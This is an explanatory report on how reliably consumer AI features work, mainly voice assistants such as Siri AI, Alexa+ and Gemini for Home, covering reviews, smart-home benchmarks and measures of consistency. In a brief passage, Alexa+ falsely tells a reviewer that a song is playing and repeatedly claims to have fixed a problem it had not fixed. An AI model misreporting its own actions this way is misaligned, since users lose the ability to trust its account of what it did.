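# AI features in consumer software: what vendors claim and how reliably they work

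## What consumer AI features are and what it means for one to be reliable

An AI feature is a function in a consumer product that depends on a language model. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces its output piece by piece, picking each piece by probability. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do a growing number of functions in products such as phones, speakers and mail apps, which people bought for other reasons.

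Voice assistants like Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa carry out spoken requests, such as setting a timer or switching off a light. Some now also act inside apps, for example by finding a booking in someone's mail and adding it to the calendar. Other features summarise text, turning forty unread group messages into one line on the lock screen. Search engines now often put a written answer above the list of links.

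A language model by itself only produces output such as text. To start a timer, it needs to make a tool call, a structured instruction that makes other software act. Suppose someone asks a phone for a ten-minute pasta timer. A speech recogniser turns the sound into words (some newer systems feed the sound straight into the model). The model receives the request and a list of available tools, then writes something like "start timer, minutes: 10, label: pasta" in a fixed format. Ordinary code reads that line and starts the timer, and the model writes a short confirmation for the phone to speak. Even the small model that Apple put on its phones in 2025 could make such calls, according to Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025).

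An AI feature and the model it uses are different things, and one can be much better than the other. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) reviewed Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple released in September 2026. He judged Apple's models to be far behind those of the leading American labs, but he thought the product had advantages no rival could match, because it comes with the phone, has access to the owner's personal information and can act in the installed apps.

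### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do in at least some attempts, while reliability is how dependably it does a task across repeated attempts, different wordings and ordinary conditions. The simplest measure of a feature's performance is its success rate, the share of attempts that give users what they asked for.

Paul Kafasis asked the old Siri who had won each of the 58 Super Bowls played by then. MacRumors' *Siri Gives Eagles 33 False Super Bowl Wins in Basic Knowledge Test* (2025) reports that it got 20 right, or 34%. Siri could name a winner, but it couldn't be relied on to name the right one. The 34% applies only to those questions and doesn't measure how reliably Siri does other tasks, such as setting alarms.

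The new Siri has the same split in a milder form. In her October log in *Siri Successes and Failures*, podfeet (2026) asked Siri whether she had ever donated to a certain app. Within a second or two, it found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a matching reminder. But she calls it "very hit or miss" for the things she asks on long walks.

Better models do not automatically close this gap. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks through tool calls. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions and injected faults. Accuracy rose considerably across those releases, while the overall reliability score rose only a little. They designed that score to be independent of accuracy, so a model that fails the same task all five times counts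 as perfectly consistent. Someone using a 2026 model sees fewer failures than someone using a 2024 one, but the consistency of the model's behavior from one run to the next has improved much less.

### Why a proof can be easier than a reminder

In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A few weeks earlier, a programmer who blogs as davep (2026) wrote in *Siri is broken* that his watch used to handle timers and reminders almost instantly, but that with the new Siri these requests took around 20 seconds at best and failed more often than not.

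The failed reminder is from one person's watch, but it is compatible with a model's success at a proof. A lab needs only one successful proof, so it can let a model run for as long as it likes, throw away the failed attempts and have a computer check the one that works. A reminder gets a single attempt, and often nobody checks it until it should have gone off.

The model behind the reminder is also often much smaller. Apple describes five models behind its 2026 features. The basic one that runs on the phone has 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A larger one has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, because a phone's working memory cannot hold the rest. Apple sends harder requests to its servers, which run a main model tuned for speed and efficiency and a stronger one for the most demanding jobs. It is not obvious how much the small size hurts reliability.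 Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, though worse in most other respects.

Voice assistants also have little time to work through a problem, because people will not wait half a minute in silence for a spoken reply. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested text and voice systems on the same 278 customer-service tasks, with a simulated caller on the line. A text model that could reason before answering completed 85%. The best voice system completed 51% with clean audio and 38% with added noise, accents and interruptions. With clean audio, the voice systems came close to text models that answer without reasoning first, which suggests that much of the gap between 85% and 51% comes from having less time to reason.

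Results from September 2026 are not much better. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), another test with simulated customer calls, the best voice agent completed 44.7% of them. Success fell from 56.3% on calls with two requests to 23.8% on calls with four, partly because agents dropped an action they had already confirmed when the caller moved on to the next request. Kitchen speakers are subject to the same pressures, but none of these percentages applies to them because rebooking a flight is much harder than setting a timer.

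Speech input adds errors of its own. If the recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the model can write an otherwise correct tool call with the wrong number of minutes. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the research, covers work that traces this kind of failure. It also notes that sometimes the right response is to do nothing, as when the speaker is talking to someone else in the room. How much speech input lowers performance depends heavily on the recogniser. *Talk2Agent* (2026) tested the same agent on 60 tasks, three times each. The agent completed about 41% from typed text, 24% with one speech recogniser and 41% with another. The voices were synthetic, so performance in a real kitchen could be worse.

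Finally, a feature depends on accounts and on software that other companies run. Those services time out, limit the number of requests or return incomplete answers, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) argues that controlled tests leave these failures out. They may not be the main problem, since most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested coped well with deliberately introduced faults. But connections between products can also fail in stranger ways. In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*, Daniel Wroclawski booked a restaurant without trouble through Alexa+, the version of Alexa that Amazon rebuilt around language models. When he ordered an Uber, Alexa+ got both his home address and his destination wrong, yet it gave the correct home address when he then asked for it.

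### What a success rate means over a week

A feature with a success rate above 90% can still fail often. For someone who makes ten requests a day, or 70 a week, an 80% success rate means 14 failures a week. A 95% rate means 3.5, or one every other day, and a 99% rate means 0.7, or about one every ten days. Going from 95% to 99% therefore removes four-fifths of the failures.

The 80% figure comes from Apple. In March 2025 an executive named Walker told colleagues that the company had delayed its new Siri features because they worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Someone who used them ten times a day would see between 14 and 23 failures a week. Willison (2025), a programmer who quoted the remark on his blog, called such a failure rate unacceptable in a consumer product.

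The kind of failure matters as much as the number of failures. If a feature turns on the wrong light, the user has to ask again, but a missed alarm can make someone miss a flight. It also matters whether a person checks the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working alone.

A reliability figure means little without a baseline. The fair comparison is with whatever the feature replaced, which was rarely perfect. A summary replaces reading the messages, and a written search answer replaces opening a few links and judging them oneself. A voice assistant usually replaces an older, command-based assistant, which matches a request to one of a fixed list of commands and runs fixed code. Pixel Envy's *Sorry Siri* describes the old Siri this way and complains that users could discover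 its limits only by trying something and watching it fail.

Techlicious' *Is the New Siri Really Better?* compares the old and new Siri on everyday tasks. The reviewer asked the new Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked what other alarms there were around that time, then told it to turn those on too, and it did. The reviewer found that pre-release version clearly better than the old one, though a couple of its headline features were still disappointing. Baselines also differ between households. Wroclawski had found the old Alexa so buggy that he had started moving his smart home off it, so Alexa+ didn't have to work very well to be an improvement for him. Other owners remember the old Alexa as reliable.

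### Four kinds of claim

Vendors make four different kinds of claim about these features, and each needs its own evidence.

A claim that a feature is available requires the least. The feature must be released and working when the advertisement runs, on the devices and in the languages that the advertisement covers. Apple announced a more personal Siri in 2024. About nine months later, it said that delivery would take longer than it had thought, according to TidBITS's *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri* (2025). Apple has since settled a class action over its marketing of features that had not arrived, according to Thurrott's *What If Siri … Just Worked?*.

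A claim that a feature can do something is a claim about capability. An honest demonstration supports it, especially if outsiders can repeat it. In June 2026, Jones reran Apple's keynote demonstrations on a developer version, using questions from Jones's own life (*I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims*, 2026).

To claim that a feature does its task well, a vendor needs a success rate on a list of ordinary requests, chosen beforehand and repeated under ordinary conditions. The list has to be long. If the true rate is 99%, a reviewer who tries twenty requests has an 82% chance of seeing no failures. If it is 95%, the chance is still 36%, so twenty successes are not enough to distinguish the two rates. Vendors often publish other measures instead. Apple's graders compared answers from its new 3-billion-parameter model and the 2025 version, and preferred the new one on 45.6% of prompts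 and the old one on 23.3%. This is decent evidence of progress, but it doesn't show how often either model was right, since a grader can prefer the better of two wrong answers.

The hardest claims to test are that a feature saves time or that it outperforms a rival. Testing for time savings means timing the same tasks with and without the feature, including the minutes people spend checking results and redoing failures. Comparing it with a rival requires running the same requests on current versions of both products.

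### The sceptics and the vendors

The sceptical case starts from what people use an assistant for. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), Martin Thalberg explains why he switched Alexa+ off after a week. He had used the old Alexa for years to manage lights, timers, alarms and shopping lists, and found it useful even though it was often slow to understand him. He writes that it only had to work, not be profound. For an owner like him, many new abilities don't make up for light controls that now sometimes fail.

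Unpredictable failures also do more damage than their frequency suggests, because a user who cannot tell which request will go wrong has to check all of them, which removes the convenience. Unreliability, including this burden of checking, was the most common worry about AI in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people that Rabanser and colleagues cite. On this view, waiting may not help either, since two years of better models did little for consistency. Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, described Siri AI as better than before but still clearly in a testing phase after it had been out for almost two months.

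Vendors reply that early versions improve quickly. When Walker gave his figure of two-thirds to 80%, he added that his group could raise it, and Apple held the features back for another year and a half. After they shipped, the technology writer David Pogue ran 125 tests on them. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, shared Pogue's enthusiasm: "It's not perfect, but it's quite good." Alexa+ improved while Wroclawski was reviewing it. At first it could not find the motorised curtain in his kitchen, but some weeks later it could.

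They also argue that counting failures leaves out the requests people couldn't make before. The old Alexa could not handle the pauses and repeated words of Wroclawski's five-year-old, but Alexa+ gets his requests right almost every time. In *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, Pogue (2026) writes that he has largely stopped opening apps. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, thinks Siri fell short of Apple's marketing for fifteen years but calls the new version "*really* capable". His main complaint is that it now takes several seconds to pause the music. Vendors are betting that most people will accept such delays in exchange for a more capable assistant.

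## Voice assistants at home: from a spoken command to a timer, a reminder or a light

Someone baking might tell a kitchen speaker, "Remind me to take the bread out at half past six." The old Alexa and the old Google Assistant were command-based and handled this request with fixed code. Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, which replaces Google Assistant on speakers and displays, use language models. Both kinds of assistant have to set the same reminder, but they can make mistakes at different steps.

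### The request in a command-based assistant

The speaker runs a small program that listens for the wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". It can miss the word when an extractor fan is on, or react to a similar sound on television. After the wake word, a speech recogniser turns the user's command into text. Some of its mistakes are harmless. Suppose the user asks for a reminder at half past six to take the bread out of the oven. If the recogniser hears "bed" instead of "bread", the user will still know what the reminder was for, but if it gets the hour wrong, the reminder may come too late to stop the bread burning.

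Next, software compares the text with command patterns that developers have prepared. This sentence fits the pattern "remind me to (task) at (time)". "Don't let me forget the bread" might not fit any pattern, or the assistant might add bread to the shopping list. A rule determines whether "half past six" means morning or evening, for instance by taking whichever comes next. Fixed code then stores the reminder and plays a confirmation that a developer wrote in advance. Because the same code does both, the confirmation rarely differs from what was stored.

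All of this runs the same way every time it is given the same text, but it takes a lot of programming. The Star's *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025) reprints a New York Times review by Kevin Roose, who interviewed Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa. Rausch described the old system as a web of rules in which programmers had to build every function separately. Over the years, many owners also learned to "speak Alexa", using phrases they knew would work.

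### The same request with a language model

At an Amazon conference in December 2025, the engineer Luu Tran described how Alexa+ handles a reminder, according to an automatic transcript Kazuya posted in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Wake word detection and speech recognition still come first. The model then routes the request, choosing which part of the system, or "expert" in Amazon's terms, should handle it. Tran gave the example of a request for a warning if the dog hadn't eaten by noon, which could go to the notification, reminder or calendar expert. He thought routing was probably the hardest and most important step, because later steps can rarely recover from a wrong choice. For example, a reminder sent to the wrong expert might become a calendar entry with no audible alert.

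The chosen expert offers several functions, and the model has to pick one, such as creating a reminder rather than changing an existing one. It then writes the arguments, the values the function needs. For a reminder, these include the time, the message, how often to repeat it and where to announce it. A mistake in either step produces a valid tool call for the wrong thing, such as a reminder for half past six tomorrow morning or one that goes off on the bedroom speaker.

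Ordinary code then runs the tool call, which can fail if a login has expired or a device is offline. Finally, the assistant speaks a reply, which a language model may have written.

When a model writes that reply, it can confirm a reminder that was never set, which a command-based assistant seldom does. The model produces a likely sentence, and "I'll remind you at 6:30" is likely whether the tool call worked, failed or was never made. Engineers can prevent much of this by having the code that stores the reminder also supply the confirmation. In his summer 2026 review, *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, David Pogue describes asking for a song and getting 23 seconds of silence. When he asked whether the device had crashed, Alexa+ replied that it was fine and that the song should be playing. Users can easily notice that a song isn't playing, but they won't notice a missing reminder until after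 6:30.

A confirmation can also be true but misleading. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated home with a scheduler that, according to the paper, works like those on real platforms. When the assistant schedules a light to go off in ten minutes, the scheduler confirms that it has stored the plan. It doesn't check whether the commands will work, because the state of the devices may change before then. The assistant can therefore correctly tell the owner that the plan is in place, but get no error message if a command later fails and the light stays on.

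### How errors multiply

Tran warned that in a system with so many steps "the errors compound". Five of these steps are recognising the speech, routing, choosing the function, writing the arguments and running the tool call. If each works 98% of the time, all five work together about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). If each works 99.5% of the time, the result is about 97.5%. Someone who makes ten requests a day would have almost seven failures a week in the first case and fewer than two in the second. To get 99% overall, each step has to work about 99.8% of the time.

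This calculation assumes that a failure in one step makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. Real failures tend to cluster. A mumbled sentence can upset both the speech recognition and the routing, and then two failures spoil only one request. If all five steps always failed on the same requests, the overall success rate would be 98%. If no two steps ever failed on the same request, it would be exactly 90%, barely below the calculated rate.

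A command-based assistant also works in steps, but once it has the right text and a matching command, fixed code does the rest and rarely fails. A language-model assistant has several steps after speech recognition that can each go wrong. It can also repair some mistakes, which multiplying the steps' success rates doesn't account for. Seo and colleagues found that in more than 40% of the direct commands that models completed in the simulated home, the model had first made an invalid tool call, read the error message and tried again. The scheduler returns no error message, so a mistake in a timed command usually goes uncorrected.

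### Joining language models to old devices

In September 2023, David Limp, then Amazon's head of devices, demonstrated a version of Alexa based on a language model (Goldman, 2024, *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*). Amazon described the reliable use of APIs, the interfaces through which programs operate one another, as an unsolved problem for such models that year. The company announced Alexa+ in February 2025, began a slow rollout in March and opened it to everyone with a compatible Echo speaker early in 2026.

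Amazon says in its technical account of the launch that it built a new layer between the models and the services and devices they control. The layer lets a model make several tool calls in a row, for example to book lunch and then text a friend about it. If a business has no suitable API, Alexa+ can use the company's website as a person would. Amazon groups systems, functions and instructions into what it calls experts, which together cover tens of thousands of services and devices. A router sends each request to the model that suits it best. Rausch told Roose that the company had combined more than 70 models, including its own and some from outside suppliers such as Anthropic.

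Getting the models to use the experts correctly took a lot of trial and error. Tran's team first put examples of requests and matching tool calls into the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the request. This helped, but as they added another example for each bug they found, accuracy began to fall because the models overlooked things in the crowded prompt or followed one example too closely. A list of the lamps in the house helped with "turn on the lights" but made requests for music less accurate. The team eventually removed many of the examples and redesigned the functions so that their purpose was obvious.

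Google has a similar problem but has described its solution in less detail. According to Google's *Gemini for Home*, a post for developers, manufacturers had already connected more than 800 million devices through its cloud interfaces and through Matter, an industry standard for smart-home equipment. Gemini uses those same connections, and manufacturers got the basic conversational features without having to do anything. In the same post, Google warns them that a Gemini home is only as good as its device integrations. A better model can't do much if the system has recorded a lamp as something else. Pogue had this problem with Alexa, whose app listed his Sonos speaker as a smart light.

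### Why the replies became slower

In an early internal demonstration, Alexa+ took more than 30 seconds to play a song, a delay that Rausch called "excruciating". Much of the delay comes from generating text, because a language model can process many words of a prompt at once but produces its output one piece at a time. Tran said that with Amazon's models, generating a piece of text took orders of magnitude longer than processing one. A single request can also require several rounds of generation, since the model has to select an expert, select a function and write the arguments.

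Amazon's engineers took several steps to reduce the delay. Alexa+ starts loading the account and time zone as soon as it detects the wake word, and it can begin routing the request before the owner has finished speaking. It reuses earlier processing for the parts of the prompt that never change. The team also stopped the models from writing out their reasoning before they act. Tran acknowledged that written reasoning can make a model more accurate, but he considered it far too slow for a voice product.

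Seo and colleagues measured both accuracy and speed on requests to do something at a set time. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it acts, completed 50% of the requests and took about 27 seconds on average. GPT-5.1, which does, completed 60% and took about two minutes. These are research set-ups without Amazon's shortcuts, so a real speaker should be much quicker.

Google has given no comparable explanation for Gemini for Home. CE Pro's *Google Gemini Update Highlights the Challenges LLMs Can Face in Smart Homes* suggests that the model needs a few seconds to process a complex request, as chatbots do, but describes this as unconfirmed.

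### What reviewers found

Roose tried Alexa+ in the summer of 2025 on an Echo Show 8, a speaker with a screen. It set three kitchen timers from one sentence and emailed him an itinerary for San Diego. One morning he asked it to cancel an alarm, as he had asked the old Alexa hundreds of times, and nothing happened. It also named the wrong box grater as the recommendation of the review site Wirecutter and failed to find a document he had emailed to it. He went back to the old version. Futurism reports that he said on a podcast that August that Alexa+ could no longer reliably set and cancel alarms, a core use for him. He thought the hard part was combining language models with older systems.

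Jason Del Rey's first impression that July was milder. He warned readers in *Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback* (2025) that he wasn't writing a formal review.

Jennifer Pattison Tuohy tested Alexa+ for The Verge in autumn 2025, and Siegler quotes her findings. Lights and thermostats responded fast enough, but she sometimes waited over ten seconds for the weather or a song. The old Alexa would run her bathroom fan for 15 minutes when she asked. Alexa+ sometimes said it needed to create a routine, a stored automation, and then didn't run it. At other times it said "Sure", turned the fan on and never turned it off. She tried about a dozen times without getting a consistent result. Turning the fan off required a command that takes effect later, and the models in the simulated home also had trouble with such commands.

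Daniel Wroclawski of Consumer Reports, who got access to Alexa+ in October 2025, had much better results. He could say "the light over the sink" instead of the lamp's exact name, and when he remarked that the bathroom was damp, the exhaust fan came on. He could now control the lights, thermostat and blinds with one sentence. Alexa+ also correctly set up an automation he described aloud, which turned on the backyard lights if a camera detected movement in the middle of the night. Its memory was less dependable. It recalled his mother's apple pie recipe perfectly at first, but two weeks later he had to prompt it several times before it found the recipe.

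Gizmodo's *New Voice Assistants Are Officially a Whiff (for Now)* describes a couple of months of using Google's Gemini for Home, up to early 2026. The writer liked being able to give several commands at once, but found the assistant much slower than its predecessor and sometimes worse at understanding. The article also calls Alexa+ a disappointment, but bases this on other people's reviews and complaints on Reddit.

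Reviews like these are good evidence that a failure exists. Roose had used the same words hundreds of times, so bad phrasing is unlikely to be why his alarm command was ignored. Tuohy's dozen attempts also make a fluke unlikely. But most reviewers don't count their successes, so readers can't work out a failure rate. Reviewers also tend to try what is new or interesting, in one home and on one set of accounts, so Wroclawski's house and Tuohy's could both be typical.

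Pogue gave Alexa+ 135 tasks, and it got about half of them right. With that many tasks, chance could move the result by about eight percentage points either way, so luck can't explain such a poor score. The choice of tasks matters more. Many came from "50+ things to try with Alexa+", a list on Amazon's marketing page, so the test is a fair check of the advertising but a poor estimate of how often a timer fails. Calendar requests worked flawlessly. The failures also weren't independent. Several of the music failures happened because Alexa+ had his Spotify account listed as free, and free accounts can't play songs on request. Instead of telling him this, it kept playing the wrong songs and saying it had fixed the problem.

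Amazon told Pogue that most customers had a different experience, that use of Alexa+ was growing, and that feedback was increasingly positive. It had started to fix several of the bugs he encountered. He may well have been unlucky, and Amazon has the records to show it, but its statement did not include a success rate.

### What controlled tests measure

Researchers have tried to measure such rates with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Smart-home benchmarks run in software. A model gets a typed request and either a description of a house or tools for looking around it. A program then usually checks whether the model sent the right commands or left the right devices in the right state.

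In *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) generated more than 170,000 instructions for 100 simulated homes and tested 13 models on about a tenth of the instructions. Some instructions were impossible, such as switching an air purifier to high in a room that has none. Seo and colleagues tested 18 models on 600 requests in a simulated home, half of them impossible. *SMH-Bench* (2026), from a team that includes researchers at the appliance maker Midea, tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks in homes with up to 135 devices.

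| Benchmark | Best model overall | Direct command | Several devices | Timed or automatic action | Impossible request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | o3-mini, given examples | 83.8% | 57.5% | not tested | 88.4% (one device), 64.0% (several) |
| Seo and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 86% | no separate score | 56% to 72% | 92% (direct), 44% to 100% (timed) |
| *SMH-Bench* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 84.4% | 64.0% | no separate score |

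The scores for several devices look much like the multiplication of errors described earlier. In the instructions from Li and colleagues, requests for several devices that could be carried out involved about three devices on average. With 83.8% success on one device, o3-mini should get all three right about 59% of the time, and it managed 57.5%. Longer requests that mixed possible and impossible parts involved about six devices. The same model got everything right in only 38.5% of these, although it handled single commands of either kind correctly in well over 80% of cases. Someone who asks a home assistant to do six things in one command takes a similar risk.

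In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, never fully succeeded when a request named several devices and every part of it was impossible. That result overstates the failure, because the test had only 97 such requests and the model scored 55% with partial credit. It spotted many of the impossible parts, but never all of them in one request. About a third of its errors across the benchmark were formatting mistakes, in which it put quotation marks around a setting that should have had none. With four worked examples in the prompt, its success rate on the impossible requests rose from zero to 61.9%.

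An assistant that fails to recognize an impossible request may do something else instead. When asked to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that didn't exist, GPT-4.1 turned on the one in the living room. It also accepted most requests whose times contradicted each other. Of the 50 such requests set for a single moment, it caught only 12%, while GPT-5.1 caught them all. Newer models are much better at this, at least when they have time to reason.

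Timed and automatic actions remain the weak spot. No model scored higher on them in *SMH-Bench* than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 64.0% when it had to look up the devices itself and 70.7% when it was given a summary of the whole house. When Seo and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to check its own schedules, it fixed at most 18.5% of the failures. It recovered in 55% to 67% of cases when the system immediately reported that the scheduled commands had failed, but a real home can't provide that feedback before the scheduled time.

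Two other studies cover abilities that vendors advertise. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models notice that something is wrong in a house, such as a heater and an air conditioner running together. Its 4,400 samples contain no commands to carry out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 66.1% of cases when a single snapshot of the house was enough and in 57.8% when it had to follow events over time. *Trust Your Memory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers requests that depend on remembered preferences. Its training method improved results on the paper's own benchmark by up to 15.43%. When Midea tried the method for a month on a live assistant with millions of requests, task completion rose by 1.34%. A small gain makes sense because most requests to a speaker don't depend on memory, but it also shows that a benchmark improvement may not carry over fully to home use.

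These percentages are not success rates for Alexa+ or Gemini for Home. The tests leave out microphones, accents and expired logins, which would lower the scores, as well as the routing, caching and hand-built checks that companies add to their products, which could raise them. Labs have since released stronger models, but a speaker that must answer within a second or two may not be able to use them.

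### Late 2026

Google spent much of 2026 trying to make Gemini for Home faster. Android Central's *Hop to it* reports that Anish Kattukaran, who runs the Google Home products, announced an update that spring that cut the delay by roughly 30% to 40%. Those are Google's own figures, and a 40% cut would still leave a ten-second wait at six seconds. Google also shortened the replies, so the assistant now confirms an alarm with just "Alarm set for 9 AM." Android Central's *Google's Gemini for Home is finally useful enough* adds that owners can tie a timer to an event such as the start of a game. Forkast reported in 2026 that Tuohy and her colleague Nilay Patel still found Gemini for Home slower than the old Assistant.

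Amazon has mostly added features. Wilmot (2026) reported in *Alexa+ just got a major free update* that Amazon extended Alexa+'s smart-home controls, payment options and links to other companies' services in July 2026. By October, Alexa+ was free to all Amazon Prime members and ran on Echo devices, tablets, phones and the web, according to Hively (2026) in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*.

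Amazon's engineers cited more than 600 million Alexa devices, and Google's figure of 800 million refers to the lamps, locks and other equipment connected to its system. Neither figure measures how many people use the new assistants or how often their requests succeed.

The newest assistants are clearly better than the old ones at handling loosely worded requests and several commands in one sentence. There is much weaker evidence that they match the old ones on the few tasks most people ask a speaker to do. Martin Thalberg, who gave up on Alexa+ after a week, wrote in mobiFlip in November 2026 that he suspects many owners bought Alexa mainly as a remote control for the house.

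## Why the same request can succeed once and fail the next time, and what makes it steadier

Jennifer Pattison Tuohy asked Alexa+ about a dozen times to run her bathroom fan for 15 minutes and got several different outcomes. Repeatability, which the research literature calls consistency, is whether the same request gives the same outcome each time. Measuring it requires repeating the request and counting the outcomes, as the fact-checking charity Full Fact has done with chatbots.

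### Where the variation comes from

The most obvious source of variation is sampling, in which the model picks each piece of its output at random, weighted by probability. Suppose the fan request gives a 97% chance to the piece that leads to a timed command and 3% to the piece that leads to a stored routine. About one request in 33 will then produce a routine. Each piece also affects the ones after it, so one unlucky pick can change the whole response.

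Engineers can turn off this randomness with a setting called temperature, which controls how often the software picks less probable pieces of text. At zero, it always picks the most probable piece, which suits a command to turn on a light better than a request for a bedtime story.

Some variation remains even when the temperature is set to zero. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A data centre processes many people's requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two candidates for the next piece of text are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks. The same request can therefore get a different answer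 because the server is busier. An on-device model should have less of this problem, since it doesn't share its chip with other customers.

Rewording a request can also change the result. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which mean the same to a person but are different inputs to a model. People rarely repeat themselves word for word. Even when they do, the model may receive something different, because the assistant can add the time, the earlier conversation or a list of devices to the request. For example, if the assistant includes a device list, installing a new lamp changes what the model receives the next time someone says "turn on the lights".

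Finally, the vendor can change the model, its instructions or a connected service without telling anyone. Rabanser and colleagues point out that each update can alter reliability in ways that accuracy alone doesn't capture, and they recommend rerunning the same tests at regular intervals. Unlike the other sources of variation, an update can break a request permanently. A failure that goes away on a second try was probably due to chance, but if a request worked for months and now fails every time, an update is the more likely cause.

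### Counting repeated attempts

Researchers use two similarly named measures that can give very different results. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. At a 90% success rate and five attempts, pass@5 is 99.999% and pass^5 is about 59%.

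Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits the search for a proof because one success is enough. Someone who sets an alarm from Monday to Friday needs every attempt to work, so the better measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. With a 90% success rate and independent failures, that person has a 41% chance of missing at least one alarm in a week.

The standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. If an assistant succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. Calculating 0.8⁵ instead gives 33%, and this method overestimates pass^k on average. Ten attempts is a very small sample, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) addresses how to tell a real improvement from sampling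 noise in such scores.

The gap between the two measures is large even for recent models. *OpenGameEval* (2026) tested agents on 84 programming tasks in a game engine. Success fell by about 31 percentage points when the requirement changed from one success in five attempts to five out of five. Claude Fable 5 came first, though the test couldn't clearly separate the top five models. Models that did well on a single attempt also tended to do well on five out of five.

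The instability is concentrated in some tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under the same conditions and found that results varied on 18% of them for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady. On a larger set of 87 tasks, the least steady model varied on about 25%. Its results on a typical task barely changed between repeats, but where they did vary, they varied widely. Its average score hardly changed because lucky and unlucky runs cancelled out.

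An average success rate doesn't show how consistently an assistant handles the same request. One assistant might always do nine tasks in ten and never do the tenth, while another does every task nine times in ten. Both average 90%, but users of the first soon learn which task to avoid, while users of the second can't predict which request will fail. Pass^5, the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed, averages 90% for the first assistant and 59% for the second.

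Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with a score called outcome consistency. For each task, they take the success rate p over repeated runs, calculate (2p − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first assistant therefore scores 1, and the second scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64.

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which can't exceed 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The score also reflects how often two attempts at the same task end the same way. For the second assistant, that is 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which becomes 0.64 on a scale where a coin toss scores 0 and perfect consistency scores 1.

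An earlier draft of the study used a formula that mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree. The 30% to 75% range in *New Paper*, the team's announcement of that draft, is therefore effectively the share of tasks on which all five runs ended the same way, and it can't be compared with the corrected scores.

### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants. Answering them requires browsing the web, reading files and combining several facts, and people typically get over 90% right. The second was 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the model acts as a customer-service agent and a program checks whether the booking database ends up in the right state. The original test has 50 airline tasks, but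 earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of them.

The team ran each task five times, with the temperature set to zero where possible so that the remaining variation would come from numerical and server effects. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran with their defaults. The team also had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, imitating the typos and abbreviations of real users, such as "latest census pls". It also changed the formats of dates and data fields. After each task, the model rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

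Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the corrected scores. The table shows three of the 15 models, with each score averaged over the two sets of tasks. The GPT-5.2 figures are for the version without extended reasoning.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Compliance with rules | Share of accuracy kept after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
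| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 46.7% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

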